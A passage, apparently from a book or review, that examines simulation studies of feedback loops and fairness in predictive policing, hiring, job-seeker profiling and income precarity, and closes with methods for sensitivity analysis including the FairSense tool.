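Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated drug policing in Oakland, California, in 2016. They used the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts crime from the type, place and time of past crimes. The algorithm comes from earthquake research and treats each recorded crime as a tremor that may have aftershocks. For one cell of the map, the forecast rate at time t is

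λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the cell's background rate and the tᵢ are the times of its recorded crimes. Each crime triggers θ more on average, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades.

Lum and Isaac used Oakland's drug crime reports from 2010 as input, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. They compared these with estimates of drug use from public health data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reused the data. In its figures, the district with the most records had 609 incidents, 87 times as many as a randomly chosen district with 7, but its estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high.

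The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Feeding the simulated patrols' finds back into the data moved the forecasts further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

The Markup (2021) points out that the study contained no forecasts PredPol had issued. The company also says it uses neither drug offences nor arrests. Lum replied, in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, that the data were a version of the police department's crime reports. This answers only part of the objection, because drug crimes rarely have a victim who calls the police, and records of them therefore depend on patrols much more than burglary records do.

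### An urn with two districts

Ensign and colleagues reduced the loop to a model simple enough to work through by hand. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, labelled with its district. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district on the label. If the officer finds a crime there, he or she adds another ball with that label.

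Suppose the urn starts with one ball for each district, and a visit to either has a 10% chance of finding a crime. Days without a find leave the urn unchanged, so only the finds matter. The first is equally likely to be in A or B. If it is in B, two of the three balls are now labelled B, so the next find is in B with probability 2/3, and the one after that with probability 3/4. The chance that the first three finds are all in B is

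1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

An officer who chose between two identical districts by tossing a fair coin each day would make all three finds in district B only one time in eight. In the urn model, each of the four possible splits (3–0, 2–1, 1–2 and 0–3) has a probability of 1/4. All splits are also equally likely in longer runs, so the officer is as likely to end up spending 90% of the time in B as 50%.

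Starting with more records makes the final split more predictable but no more accurate. If an urn starts with 609 balls for one district and 7 for the other, the first district's share will stay close to 99%, even if the two districts have equal crime.

If a visit finds a crime with probability 10% in A and 11% in B, then B has 11/21 of the crime and should get 52.4% of the patrols.

| Balls (A, B) | Chance the officer goes to B | Chance the next find is in B |
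|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| 1, 2 | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| 1, 3 | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| 3, 1 | 25.0% | 26.8% |

In every row, the next find is more likely to be in B than B's current share of the balls would suggest. If that share is x, the chance is

0.11x / (0.10(1 − x) + 0.11x)

which is above x unless x is 0 or 1. B's share therefore tends to rise from any starting point, and Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run it reaches 100%.

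Because the crime rates are so close, B's share on the average path rises from 50% to 90% only after the urn holds more than ten billion times as many balls as it started with. Over any realistic period, early luck and old records matter more than the difference in crime rates. The runaway is faster if the rates differ more or the system discards old records. In a simulation with the Oakland figures, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 days, the officer was going almost exclusively to the district with the most records, although the correct split between that district and the runner-up would have given it 57%.

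### Discounting what patrols find

The urn model fails because it counts the crimes found in each district without dividing by the number of visits. An officer who recorded both numbers would learn that the districts yield 10 and 11 crimes per 100 visits.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that needs no such tally. After each find, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if the second label differs from the first. If B has 90% of the balls, a crime found in B goes on record 10% of the time, and one found in A 90% of the time. The daily chances of adding a ball are then

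- for A: (1 − x) × 0.10 × x
- for B: x × 0.11 × (1 − x)

The ratio between them is 10 to 11 whatever x is, so the urn settles at the correct 52.4%.

At a 90–10 split, the officer discards about 82% of the crimes found this way. A police force could instead keep every crime and weight it by the inverse of the chance of a patrol where it was found, so that a crime found in A counts 10 times and one found in B about 1.1 times. Survey statisticians use the same weighting when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

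Both methods adjust the data before it reaches the forecasting software. Ensign and colleagues tested the discarding version on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated one-year runs. The forecasts stayed around the correct share, though they were still noisy, whereas without discarding they varied widely from run to run.

The correction removes only the effect of how often officers visit. If officers record twice as many crimes per visit in A because they are stricter there, the corrected urn will show twice as much crime in A.

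### Adding reports from the public

Residents can report crimes in both districts every day, wherever the officer is. Suppose for now that their reports match the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for the long-run split when public reports have one weight and patrol finds have the rest. For the districts with rates of 10% and 11%, it gives these results:

| Weight on public reports | Long-run share of patrols in B |
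|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

Giving accurate public reports even a modest weight prevents most of the runaway feedback, but some error remains as long as crimes found by patrols also count. The error is larger when the districts differ more. When the two sources have equal weight and Oakland's top district is paired with the randomly chosen one, the formula sends the top district 66% of patrols instead of the correct 61%. To remove the remaining error, Ensign and colleagues apply their correction to crimes found by patrols but not to public reports.

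### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

This remedy fails if residents of one district report a larger share of crimes than residents of another. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but victims report 28% of it in one and 13% in the other. A police force that relied entirely on public reports would send 68% of its patrols to the first district.

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulates crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey of about 10,000 residents. Victims reported between 13% and 33% of crimes, depending on the district. The researchers generated six years of artificial crime to match each district's victimisation rate, then deleted the crimes that nobody would have reported. A forecasting model similar to PredPol's chose 50 one-kilometre cells as hot spots each day for 189 days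 in each of 50 runs.

When the forecast used all crimes, it predicted about the right number of hot spots in each district. When it used only reported crimes, Usaquén, which had the lowest reporting rate, got an average of 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes, got 126.1%. A cell in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be predicted as a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crime produced similar errors.

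This simulation has no feedback, because patrols affect neither crime nor reporting. The errors come entirely from unequal reporting, and they don't follow wealth in any simple way. Usaquén, the most under-policed district in the example, is among the richest in the city.

Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth but often picked the wrong cells, because it raised the forecast for every cell in a district by the same factor, whether the cell had little crime or many unreported crimes.

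Policing can also change how much crime people report. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in Milwaukee, where residents of Black neighbourhoods reported far less crime after publicity about police violence against an unarmed Black man. A forecast based on those reports would treat the drop in reporting as a drop in crime. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a model of Bolivia, makes reporting depend on trust in institutions and tracks actual victimisation separately, so if a reform builds trust and people report more, the model does not count the extra reports as a rise in crime.

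### A loop from random crime

In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to the forecasting model. PredPol's algorithm fits the "near repeat" theory, in which one crime makes another nearby more likely soon afterwards, partly because the offender now knows the place. Other theories explain crime by causes such as poverty or mental illness, which don't necessarily produce such clusters.

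One simulation scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so no cell was more dangerous than another. Police recorded a baseline of about 30% of crimes in every cell, and a larger share where the forecast was high. A feedback loop was visible by day 10. By day 48, the cells had split into a heavily policed group and a lightly policed one.

A feedback loop can therefore start without biased historical data, as it does in the urn model with equal crime rates. But the experiment doesn't show that the near repeat theory causes the loop, because Chapman and colleagues did not run a forecast based on a rival theory. Two of their other tests suggest that the cause is the records patrols add. The same algorithm correctly treated the random crime as background when patrols added no records, and the cells did not separate when patrols added only a few records to a high baseline.

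A further test with more realistic data was inconclusive because each cell had too few crimes. The paper presents these data as a profile of Kent, in south-east England, but they come from Hackney, in London.

Unequal reporting and patrol records can separately distort forecasts in the same city. Unequal reporting distorts a forecast from the first day, and correcting it requires surveys of victims. The distortion from patrol records builds up over time, and correcting it requires a record of where officers went.

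*Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes a simulation in which forecasts direct police patrols and the resulting data update the forecasts. The agency designed the simulation, and a team of data scientists and lawyers led by Rania Wazir ran it. The team examined low and uneven crime reporting, different rates of crime detection and improper use of machine learning. According to a summary, *EU Fundamental Rights Agency report on AI algorithm biases*, the team found that feedback loops "can easily occur in fully automated settings".

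In such a setting, no commander overrides the forecast. In a passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the agency acknowledges that real police consider many more factors before sending a patrol. The result is a warning against leaving deployment to software, and it doesn't estimate how strong the loop is in any actual city.

### Predictive and hot spots policing in Baltimore

None of these studies tested whether forecasting software is worse than the method it replaces. In that method, traditional hot spots policing, analysts map recent crimes and send officers where the crimes are densest. Semsar and colleagues compared the two approaches using crime records from Baltimore. They represented hot spots policing with *kernel density estimation* (KDE), which places a smooth bump on the map for each crime and adds the bumps together.

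| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Forecast | PredPol's algorithm, KDE on the past month, or KDE on a longer history of about a year |
| Officers | 40 or 400 |
| Chance that the public reports a crime | 0 or 0.4 |
| Crimes included | all types, or aggravated assault only |

The last three choices combine to give eight settings. The researchers ran each forecast 20 times in each setting, with each run covering 300 simulated days from 1 January 2019. The figure of 0.4 is an average of national reporting rates, weighted by Baltimore's mix of crimes.

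Each day, the forecast assigns officers to neighbourhoods. If k officers are in a neighbourhood, they detect each crime there with probability

1 − 0.5ᵏ

so one officer detects half of the crimes and two detect three-quarters. The detected and reported crimes join the records, and the forecast runs again. With public reports switched off, a neighbourhood without officers adds nothing to the data.

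Semsar and colleagues used four measures of fairness and one of accuracy. Two of the fairness measures compare the average Black neighbourhood with the average White one. The other two use the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when all neighbourhoods are equal and approaches 1 when one neighbourhood has everything.

| Measure, averaged over 300 days | Settings in which PredPol did best |
|---|---|
| Racial gap in share of officers | 5 of 8 |
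| Racial gap in share of officers ÷ share of crime | 6 of 8 |
| Gini coefficient of officers | 6 of 8 |
| Gini coefficient of officers ÷ crimes | 6 of 8 |
| Share of crimes detected | 7 of 8 |

PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but it deteriorated faster. Inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the one-month KDE and in three under the long-term KDE. Three of the four fairness measures changed fastest under PredPol in most settings. The fourth, the racial gap in officers, usually changed fastest under the one-month KDE. By the last day, the long-term KDE was detecting the most crime in six of the eight settings, so a longer simulation might have ranked the methods differently.

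The study also found that officers tended to detect more crime under forecasts with more equal neighbourhoods. This result is partly built into the detection formula. A first officer raises the detection rate in a neighbourhood by 50 percentage points, a second by 25 and a third by 12.5, so spreading officers out detects more crime unless crime is very concentrated.

### Why some settings favoured White neighbourhoods

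PredPol's algorithm shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods over the 300 days when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most simulations, so a shift towards White ones could at first narrow the gap. Semsar and colleagues found that whenever a racial gap shrank, patrols were moving away from the group that had started with more police. If the shift continues past equality, the gap reopens in the other direction.

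The choice of which crimes to include is the clearest cause, since changing it reversed the direction of the result. When all types are included, a theft counts as much as an assault, so an area with many minor crimes can outrank one with fewer violent crimes. The study does not break the result down by type of crime, but Downtown, a mostly White area, received the largest share of officers in most simulations.

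The measure adds to the effect because it averages over neighbourhoods rather than residents, and Baltimore has more Black neighbourhoods than White ones. If there were 150 Black and 50 White neighbourhoods, a busy neighbourhood that received 10% of all officers would add 0.2 percentage points to the White average if it were White, but only 0.07 to the Black average if it were Black.

The simulation also treats police records as a complete record of crime and applies the same reporting rate everywhere. If past patrols inflated recorded crime in Black neighbourhoods, extra officers there would look proportionate, and a proportionate number in White neighbourhoods might look excessive. Unequal reporting of crime, as found in Bogotá, could bias the result in either direction. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their result is better evidence that the direction of bias depends on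 the data than that Baltimore's White residents are over-policed.

### The Los Angeles field trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests from a real trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers received daily maps with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. The boxes came from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which.

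| | Foothill | North Hollywood | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arrests, analyst days | 1,016 | 1,614 | 2,840 |
| All arrests, algorithm days | 1,092 | 1,531 | 2,702 |
| Arrests in boxes, analyst days | 33 | 34 | 102 |
| Arrests in boxes, algorithm days | 61 | 57 | 208 |
| Arrests per 100 crimes in boxes, analyst days | 14.9 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Arrests per 100 crimes in boxes, algorithm days | 8.5 | 5.6 | 10.7 |

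The North Hollywood counts are adjusted for its smaller number of algorithm days. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days. In Southwest, for example, Black people made up 66% of those arrested on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime, and arrests per crime stayed level or fell.

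Arrests of Black people in the targeted blocks can rise even if the racial mix of arrests stays the same. In Southwest's targeted blocks, they rose from 71 to 158, and their share of all arrests there rose from 70% to 76%. The change in mix within these blocks was also not statistically significant, but with so few arrests the test could have missed a moderate change.

The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, so it can't show whether both methods sent police to the wrong places. Brantingham and colleagues note that the trial also doesn't show whether arrests were biased to begin with, and that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* adds that several researchers who wrote the original 2015 report on the trial had a financial stake in PredPol.

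The design was even less suited to detecting long-run feedback. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same streets, so both methods drew on the same crime history. If algorithm days had gradually distorted that history, the distortion would have affected analyst days too, and comparing the two would not have revealed it. The experiment in each division also lasted only 167 to 239 days.

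The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, using crimes reported mostly by the public. They did not use arrest data, so the feedback loop that Lum and Isaac simulated could not start. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may be warranted if a force instead bases its forecasts on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

Field trials can also test how many crime records patrols create. Akpinar and colleagues describe a trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hot spot patrols led to four arrests, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots. In the Baltimore simulation, a single officer detects half of all crimes in a neighbourhood and prevents none. If real patrols mostly deter crime, they reduce reports from the places they visit, and a forecast based on those reports may then send patrols away from places where they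 are preventing crime.

A trial of long-run feedback would have to assign whole districts to one method for several years and train each method's forecasts only on records from the districts using it. It would also need regular surveys of victims, because researchers can't tell from police records alone whether crime has changed or only its detection.

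## What hiring and job-support simulations predict

Decisions about jobs change people more directly than patrols do in the policing simulations, because workers train for the jobs they expect to get, and a first job gives them the record they need for the next. Labour-market models produce different results mainly because they make different assumptions about how much a group's current success improves its members' later chances.

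### A temporary constraint on entry jobs

Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, modelled two groups of workers with the same spread of ability but different reputations. A group's reputation is the share of all its members who have recently done well in skilled jobs. Training costs less in a group with a high reputation, because its members have better access to resources. Each worker goes through these steps:

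1. The worker trains if the wage for skilled work covers the cost of training.
2. Training makes it more likely, but not certain, that the worker is qualified.
3. Firms in an entry market see the worker's training and group, and hire or reject. A rejected worker never gets another chance at skilled work.
4. A hired worker chooses high or low effort. High effort makes a good result more likely, but it costs unqualified workers more.
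5. The worker later moves to a permanent market, where firms ignore group and hire only people with a consistently good record.
6. Good results raise the group's reputation, which makes training cheaper for its next generation.

Suppose firms in the entry market use one training cut-off for everyone. Training costs more in the disadvantaged group B, so only its most able members reach the cut-off. If firms hire half of group W and a fifth of group B, and 80% of the people they hire do well, the groups' reputations are 40% and 16%. Group B's lower reputation keeps its training more expensive, so the next generation faces the same problem even though every firm treats equally trained applicants alike.

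Hu and Chen instead require demographic parity in the entry market and place no constraint on the permanent market. Entry-market firms therefore hire the same share of each group and accept less training from group B.

Their proof that the groups then converge has two parts, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose 84% of qualified workers and 60% of unqualified workers do well. If 80% of group W's hires and 50% of group B's are qualified, then 79.2% of W's hires and 72.0% of B's do well. The 30-point gap in qualifications becomes a 7.2-point gap in results. A gap of this kind always shrinks at this stage, because some unqualified people succeed and some qualified people fail.

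If each point of difference in results creates at most one point of difference in the next generation's qualifications, that generation's gap in results is at most 1.7 points, and the groups soon reach a shared equilibrium. Firms then hire equal shares of each group without being required to, so the constraint no longer affects them.

Hu and Chen prove the first part but effectively assume the second. They correctly argue that reputation is proportional to results under the constraint, but this does not show how steeply training responds to reputation. In the example, the groups stop converging if each one-point gap in results creates a gap of more than about 4.2 points (1/0.24) in qualifications.

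The model also assumes that both groups have equal ability and that permanent employers judge people only by their record. Real employers may undo some of the gain from equal entry. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) simulates an algorithm that draws up a shortlist and a manager who hires from it. It compares seven screening algorithms, some with fairness constraints, and finds large differences in the diversity of the people hired.

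Hu and Chen also prove that the shared equilibrium makes some of group B better off and nobody in group W worse off, provided firms want more skilled workers than they can find. The group W workers who lose entry jobs would not have been good enough for permanent ones. However, this counts only permanent jobs, and a displaced worker also loses the skilled wage in the entry market, minus the cost of training. Hu and Chen acknowledge that outcomes on the way to equality may satisfy no definition of fairness, which matters to anyone who judges the whole path, as Fazelpour and colleagues do.

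The convergence proof also doesn't establish the claim that the constraint can be temporary, because it assumes the constraint is in force. The paper's analysis of group-blind hiring shows that gaps need not shrink without it. If firms return to a single cut-off and chance puts one group slightly ahead, the gap may not close.

### Equal groups that separate by chance

Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, studied how far chance alone can separate two identical groups. Their main example is college admission, but they also apply the model to promotions and fellowships.

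Each group has N people, who are either "high" or "low" types, and a programme can admit a share α of the whole population. It admits high types first and, within each type, admits both groups at the same rate. An admitted person becomes a high type in the next generation with probability p. A rejected high type stays high with a much smaller probability q, and a rejected low type stays low.

On average, the share of high types in each group settles at αp. With places for 30% of people and p at 90%, that is 27%. But individual runs keep drifting away from equality and back. Near this resting point, the equations imply that the expected gap in the next generation is

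(1 − α)p / (1 − αp) × the current gap

which is 0.86 times the current gap in this example. A gap therefore halves about every five generations, while chance keeps creating new ones. With 100 people in each group, the typical gap works out at about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 it is about half a point.

Chance matters more when places are scarce. In simulations with places for only 10% of people and about ten people per group, all the high types typically belonged to one group when the gap was at its widest in 100 generations. Gaps also last longer when the programme is effective. Raising p from 90% to 99% increases the time a gap takes to halve from five generations to about 48, because almost everyone who gets in then keeps the advantage.

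Pokharel and colleagues then add a small in-group advantage, which could represent contacts who help people find work. In whichever group has more high types, *rejected* members have an extra probability ε of being high types in the next generation. With α = 30%, p = 90%, q = 0 and ε = 3%, solving their equations gives 35% high types in the leading group and 20% in the other. The leading group gets 62% of the places, and the gap between the groups does not fade.

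A larger advantage eventually shuts the trailing group out of the programme. With the same p and q, this happens once ε reaches 2α(1 − p)/(1 − 2α):

| Places, as a share of the population | In-group advantage that excludes the trailing group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 40% |

Pokharel and colleagues found similar effects when they simulated 1,000 individuals whose ability could take any value. Without an in-group advantage, each group received about half the places. When rejected members of the leading group gained an average of 0.06 points of ability per generation, compared with 1.0 for admission, that group took about 60% of the places. At 0.24 points or more, its share often exceeded 70%. Nothing in this simulation pulls ability back towards the average, so families that win places early tend to keep them. They expect the same pattern in richer models, but a pull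 towards the average could weaken it.

The lasting gap in the simpler model also depends on the assumption that a group leading by one person receives the same bonus as one leading by thousands. If the bonus instead grew in proportion to the lead, small gaps in the 30% example would still fade on average as long as a ten-point lead brought a bonus of less than about two points. As in Hu and Chen's proof, the result depends on how steeply a group's lead improves its members' chances. The form of the feedback also matters in the admissions model by Puranik and colleagues, where minority applicants increase under plain reinforcement but can decline under role-model reinforcement.

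The cause of gaps between two groups affects what a regulator should do once they reach parity. If gaps come only from chance, a small new gap isn't a sign of unfair treatment, and correcting every one would mean reacting to noise. If there is an in-group advantage, parity lasts only until one group happens to get ahead, so ending the intervention at parity lets a lasting gap form.

A regulator cannot tell these cases apart using a single year's figures, and waiting to see whether the gap closes could take generations. A faster test would be to compare similar rejected applicants from both groups. If those from the leading group recover more often, the regulator has direct evidence of an in-group advantage.

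### Deciding which job seekers get help

Public employment services can also help people improve their skills. Austria's service began using a tool that rates job seekers' prospects as low, moderate or high. It was meant to favour the moderate group, where help seemed most cost-effective. Its use of gender as a predictor caused a public controversy.

Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*, built an agent-based model inspired by this system, though not a copy of it. Each simulated person has two skills, x₁ and x₂, and the average of the two is their total skill, s. Both groups have the same distribution of x₁, but the privileged group has a higher average x₂. The chance of finding a job at each step is

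1 / (1 + e^−(as − c + b))

where a and c are constants and b is the market's bias. In the unbiased market b is zero, and in the biased one it is +1 for the privileged group and −1 for the other. Someone with a 10% chance in the unbiased market would have a 23% chance in the biased one if privileged and 4% if not.

Employers see both skills, but the employment service sees only x₁ and the person's group. It uses logistic regression to predict who will take a long time to find work. The service refits the model as more people find jobs, so its earlier decisions increasingly shape the data.

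In Scher and colleagues' simulation, one round of help closes 0.2% of the gap between a person's skills and the maximum. People with high predicted prospects receive one round and return to the job market at the next step, while those with low predicted prospects receive six rounds but cannot take a job for five steps. The researchers compared four schemes: help for everyone, help only for people predicted to have low prospects, help only for people predicted to have high prospects, and help that is half as effective for people wrongly predicted to have low prospects. They ran each with and without group membership as a predictor.

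| Measure | Group not used | Group used |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in average skill among job seekers | almost unchanged, with one exception | shrinks under all four schemes, but never to zero |
| Share of "low" labels given to high-prospect people because of their group | 0% | about 10–20%, and roughly double in the biased market |
| True negative rate | slightly higher in the privileged group | higher in the underprivileged group |

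The true negative rate is the share of low-prospect people the tool labels low. Scher and colleagues call equality on this measure equal opportunity, but their text describes the measure as the share of "low" labels that are correct, which is a different quantity.

The first two measures conflict. Using group membership narrows the skill gap, but 10 to 20% of the people the tool labels "low" would have been labelled "high" had they belonged to the other group. In the run the paper details, the skill gap levelled off about 100 steps after the help began. The mislabelling continued until the end of the simulations.

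The harm from a wrong label depends on who receives help. If help goes only to people predicted low, someone wrongly predicted low loses five steps of job search but gets extra training. If help goes only to people predicted high, that person loses the same five steps and gets no training.

The skill gap can also shrink for reasons that have little to do with helping the disadvantaged group. The exception in the table occurred in the biased market, when only people predicted high received help. Skilled members of the privileged group found jobs quickly and left the pool, which lowered the average skill of those who remained. People who stay unemployed too long also leave the simulation, so they no longer count toward the gap. Newcomers always come from the same unequal population, so it isn't surprising that the gap never reached zero.

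The choice of whom to help made little difference to inequality, except that helping only people with high predicted prospects reduced the gap least when the tool used group membership. But the model has no shortage of jobs. In a market with a fixed number of vacancies, a person who gains skills could take a job that someone else would otherwise have gotten.

Predicting who will struggle is also different from predicting who will benefit from help. Suppose support lowers one person's risk of long-term unemployment from 80% to 75% and another's from 50% to 30%. A service that prioritizes people by risk would choose the first person, although support lowers the second person's risk four times as much. In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) simulated several ways of allocating support and found no evidence for the efficiency claims behind Austrian-style targeting.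 Allocating support by its estimated effect on each person could significantly reduce both long-term unemployment and the gender gap in finding work again.

Scher and colleagues used artificial data because they had no openly available records, and they chose settings that gave stable results. Better data exist. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) evaluates a hypothetical profiling system with a 2% sample of German labour-market records, which contains over 60 million entries from 1970 to 2021. Such records could be used to estimate how quickly people with different histories find work.

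### Following one worker's income

All these models measure fairness by comparing groups, which can hide what happens to individuals. Suppose half of a population earns $3,000 a month and the other half $1,000. The Gini coefficient is 0.25 every month, whether the same people always earn $1,000 or everyone alternates between the two incomes.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and colleagues (2021), in *Precarity*, simulated the instability that such figures miss. Nokhiz (2024), in *Modeling and Simulation of Artificial Societies to Study Precarity and Inequity*, developed the work further. Both use an index of *precarity*, or instability in a person's life:

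0.2 × starting position + 0.8 × variability × (1 + net decline)^1.2

A worse starting position gives a higher value. Net decline is the share of downward moves minus the share of upward moves, with some moves weighted more than others. Variability depends on how many different states a person passes through and how often they switch. If two workers each have four good months and four bad ones, but the first changes state once and the second changes every month, the first has a variability score of 0.38 and the second has a score of 1.

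In the first simulation, households drawn from US income data faced ten rounds of automated decisions about a benefit, and each decision could raise or lower their income by 10%. Low-income households became clearly more precarious, while high-income households stayed about as secure or became more secure.

A later version follows 1,000 people for 60 months. They must cover basic needs and cannot borrow. A classifier assesses their financial well-being from their income and savings. Every 25 months, its decision permanently raises or lowers their income by 40%. Temporary changes of 60% occur every 20 months.

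Nokhiz compared two workers who had $43,800 each in assets and earned $3,930 and $3,910 a month, and found that their finances diverged widely. If the classifier's cut-off falls between them, a single decision raises the first worker's income to $5,502 a month and cuts the second's to $2,346, and the next decision uses these new incomes. The group averages may not change if the two workers belong to different groups and other pairs diverge in the opposite direction.

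The size of this effect depends partly on the assumption that the classifier must give everyone either a large rise or a large cut in income. A version that left most incomes unchanged would show whether small differences still grow.

To test when help works best, Nokhiz also gave the worse-off worker in each of 50 pairs a 12-month tax break. The table shows how many months the worker had more money than they would have had without the tax break.

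| Start of tax break | Unstable "gig" worker | Worker with slightly lower income |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 41.3 months | 33.4 months |
| Month 24 | 19.2 months | 33.1 months |
| Month 48 | 4.7 months | 11.1 months |

She concludes that the benefits of early help generally last longer. However, a tax break that starts in month 48 has only about 12 months left to show a benefit. For the worker with slightly lower income, the benefit of late help lasted for over 90% of the remaining time, compared with 56% for early help, so these figures don't show that late help wore off sooner. The gig worker's results still support early help when the benefit is measured as a share of the remaining time.

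Early help also left workers with more savings at the end, but the published equations multiply unspent savings by 1.10 every month. At that rate savings triple in a year, which greatly exaggerates the value of receiving money early.

Unstable hours can harm workers even if their average pay stays the same. *Counting Hours, Counting Losses* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and colleagues, 2025) models workers who know their income for the next few weeks and have to guess the rest. Workers with more notice can cut spending before a week of low pay. The paper also proves that, in some cases, the benefit of notice grows in proportion to its length. An audit that compares only average pay would miss this benefit.

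Checks on individual employers can also miss people whom every employer rejects. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that employers who use the same software may reject the same applicants. If ten employers each interview half the applicants from every group, each employer satisfies demographic parity. About one applicant in 1,000 gets no interview if the employers decide independently, but half get none if the employers all use the same tool and rank applicants identically.

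### What each simulation includes

Few of these studies combine a learner, a fairness constraint and simulated individuals. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* comes close, with a learner that evaluates one candidate at a time, drawn from Belgian population data, and is rewarded for hiring people who improve the team's skills and mix of languages. But its decisions change only the team, so a rejected candidate never loses skills or gives up.

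| Study | Learner | Fairness constraint | Individuals | Do decisions change people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Chen | none | equal entry rates | no, group equations | yes |
| Pokharel and colleagues | none | equal rates within each type, built into the rule | yes, in the richer simulation | yes |
| Scher and colleagues | prediction model without a reward | none | yes | yes |
| Nokhiz | classifier without a reward | none | yes | yes |
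| *FAReL* | reinforcement learner | a goal to trade off, not a fixed limit | yes | no |

Scher and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to find better ways of helping job seekers, and their model would be a good starting point. The algorithm could choose what help each person gets and receive a reward when people find work, with a limit on how many people it labels as having low job prospects because of their group.

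The researcher would have to choose carefully whose skills to measure. If the learner also earned a reward for narrowing the skill gap between groups among current job seekers, it could concentrate help on skilled members of the privileged group, who would find jobs and leave the pool, which would narrow the measured gap. Measuring the gap among everyone who ever entered the simulation, including people who found work or gave up, would remove that incentive.

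## Testing a result against other assumptions and against data

In the lending, policing and employment models, the direction of a result often depended on one assumption. The same constraint could narrow or widen a gap depending on how agents were assumed to respond, and in Baltimore a forecast shifted patrols towards Black or White neighbourhoods depending on which crimes it used. Researchers therefore have to use sensitivity analysis to find which assumptions a result depends on, then check those assumptions against data.

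### Sensitivity analysis in six steps

1. List the assumptions, including those hidden in the code, such as a rule that nobody can leave.
2. Separate what a designer controls, such as the lender's cut-off, from what the world decides, such as how far a default lowers a credit score.
3. Vary both kinds, in combination as well as one at a time.
4. Run each combination with enough random seeds to tell its effect from chance.
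5. Rank the assumptions by their influence on the result.
6. Report the values at which the conclusion reverses.

The second step determines what to do with the answer. The lender can change the cut-off if that matters most, but if the damage from a default matters most, someone has to measure that damage before anyone relies on the result.

The last step gives the threshold at which a result reverses, which a ranking leaves out. In the one-step lending model by Liu and colleagues, a loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying raises the borrower's score on average when a default lowers it by 150 points. The loan lowers the score on average if a default takes off more than 175 points. A reader can compare that figure with real credit records without rerunning the model.

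### FairSense

*FairSense* presents a tool of the same name that automates most of these steps. In each cycle of the loop, a *projection function* draws the people the system assesses, such as this month's loan applicants. A prediction model estimates their risk, and a decision-maker turns the estimates into decisions. A *shift function* then randomly changes the population in response to these decisions. In the lending case, it draws score changes from one normal distribution after an approval and from another after a refusal.

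The user lists possible values for each parameter, and the tool simulates the combinations. For its rankings, it scores each run by the largest increase in unfairness since the first step:

score = max F(sₜ) − F(s₁)

where F(sₜ) is the gap between groups at step t. It repeats each combination with new random draws until

1.96 × SD / (mean × √m) < 0.05

where m is the number of runs so far, and the mean and standard deviation (SD) describe their scores. At that point the margin of error, at 95% confidence, is less than 5% of the mean. If the SD is a tenth of the mean, 16 runs are enough. If it equals the mean, the rule requires 1,537. A minimum number of runs would be a sensible addition, since the first few can agree by chance.

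This rule doesn't suit a gap that can favour either group, because the average may be close to zero. One objective in Eutopia produced an average wealth gap of $208,000 with an SD of $1.33 million, so the rule would require about 63,000 runs. A researcher who only needs to know the average gap to within $250,000 could stop after about 110 runs.

To rank the parameters, the tool fits a linear regression that predicts the score from each parameter and each pair of parameters. It then calculates η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in scores that each term accounts for. By convention, 1% is a small effect, 6% a medium one and 14% a large one.

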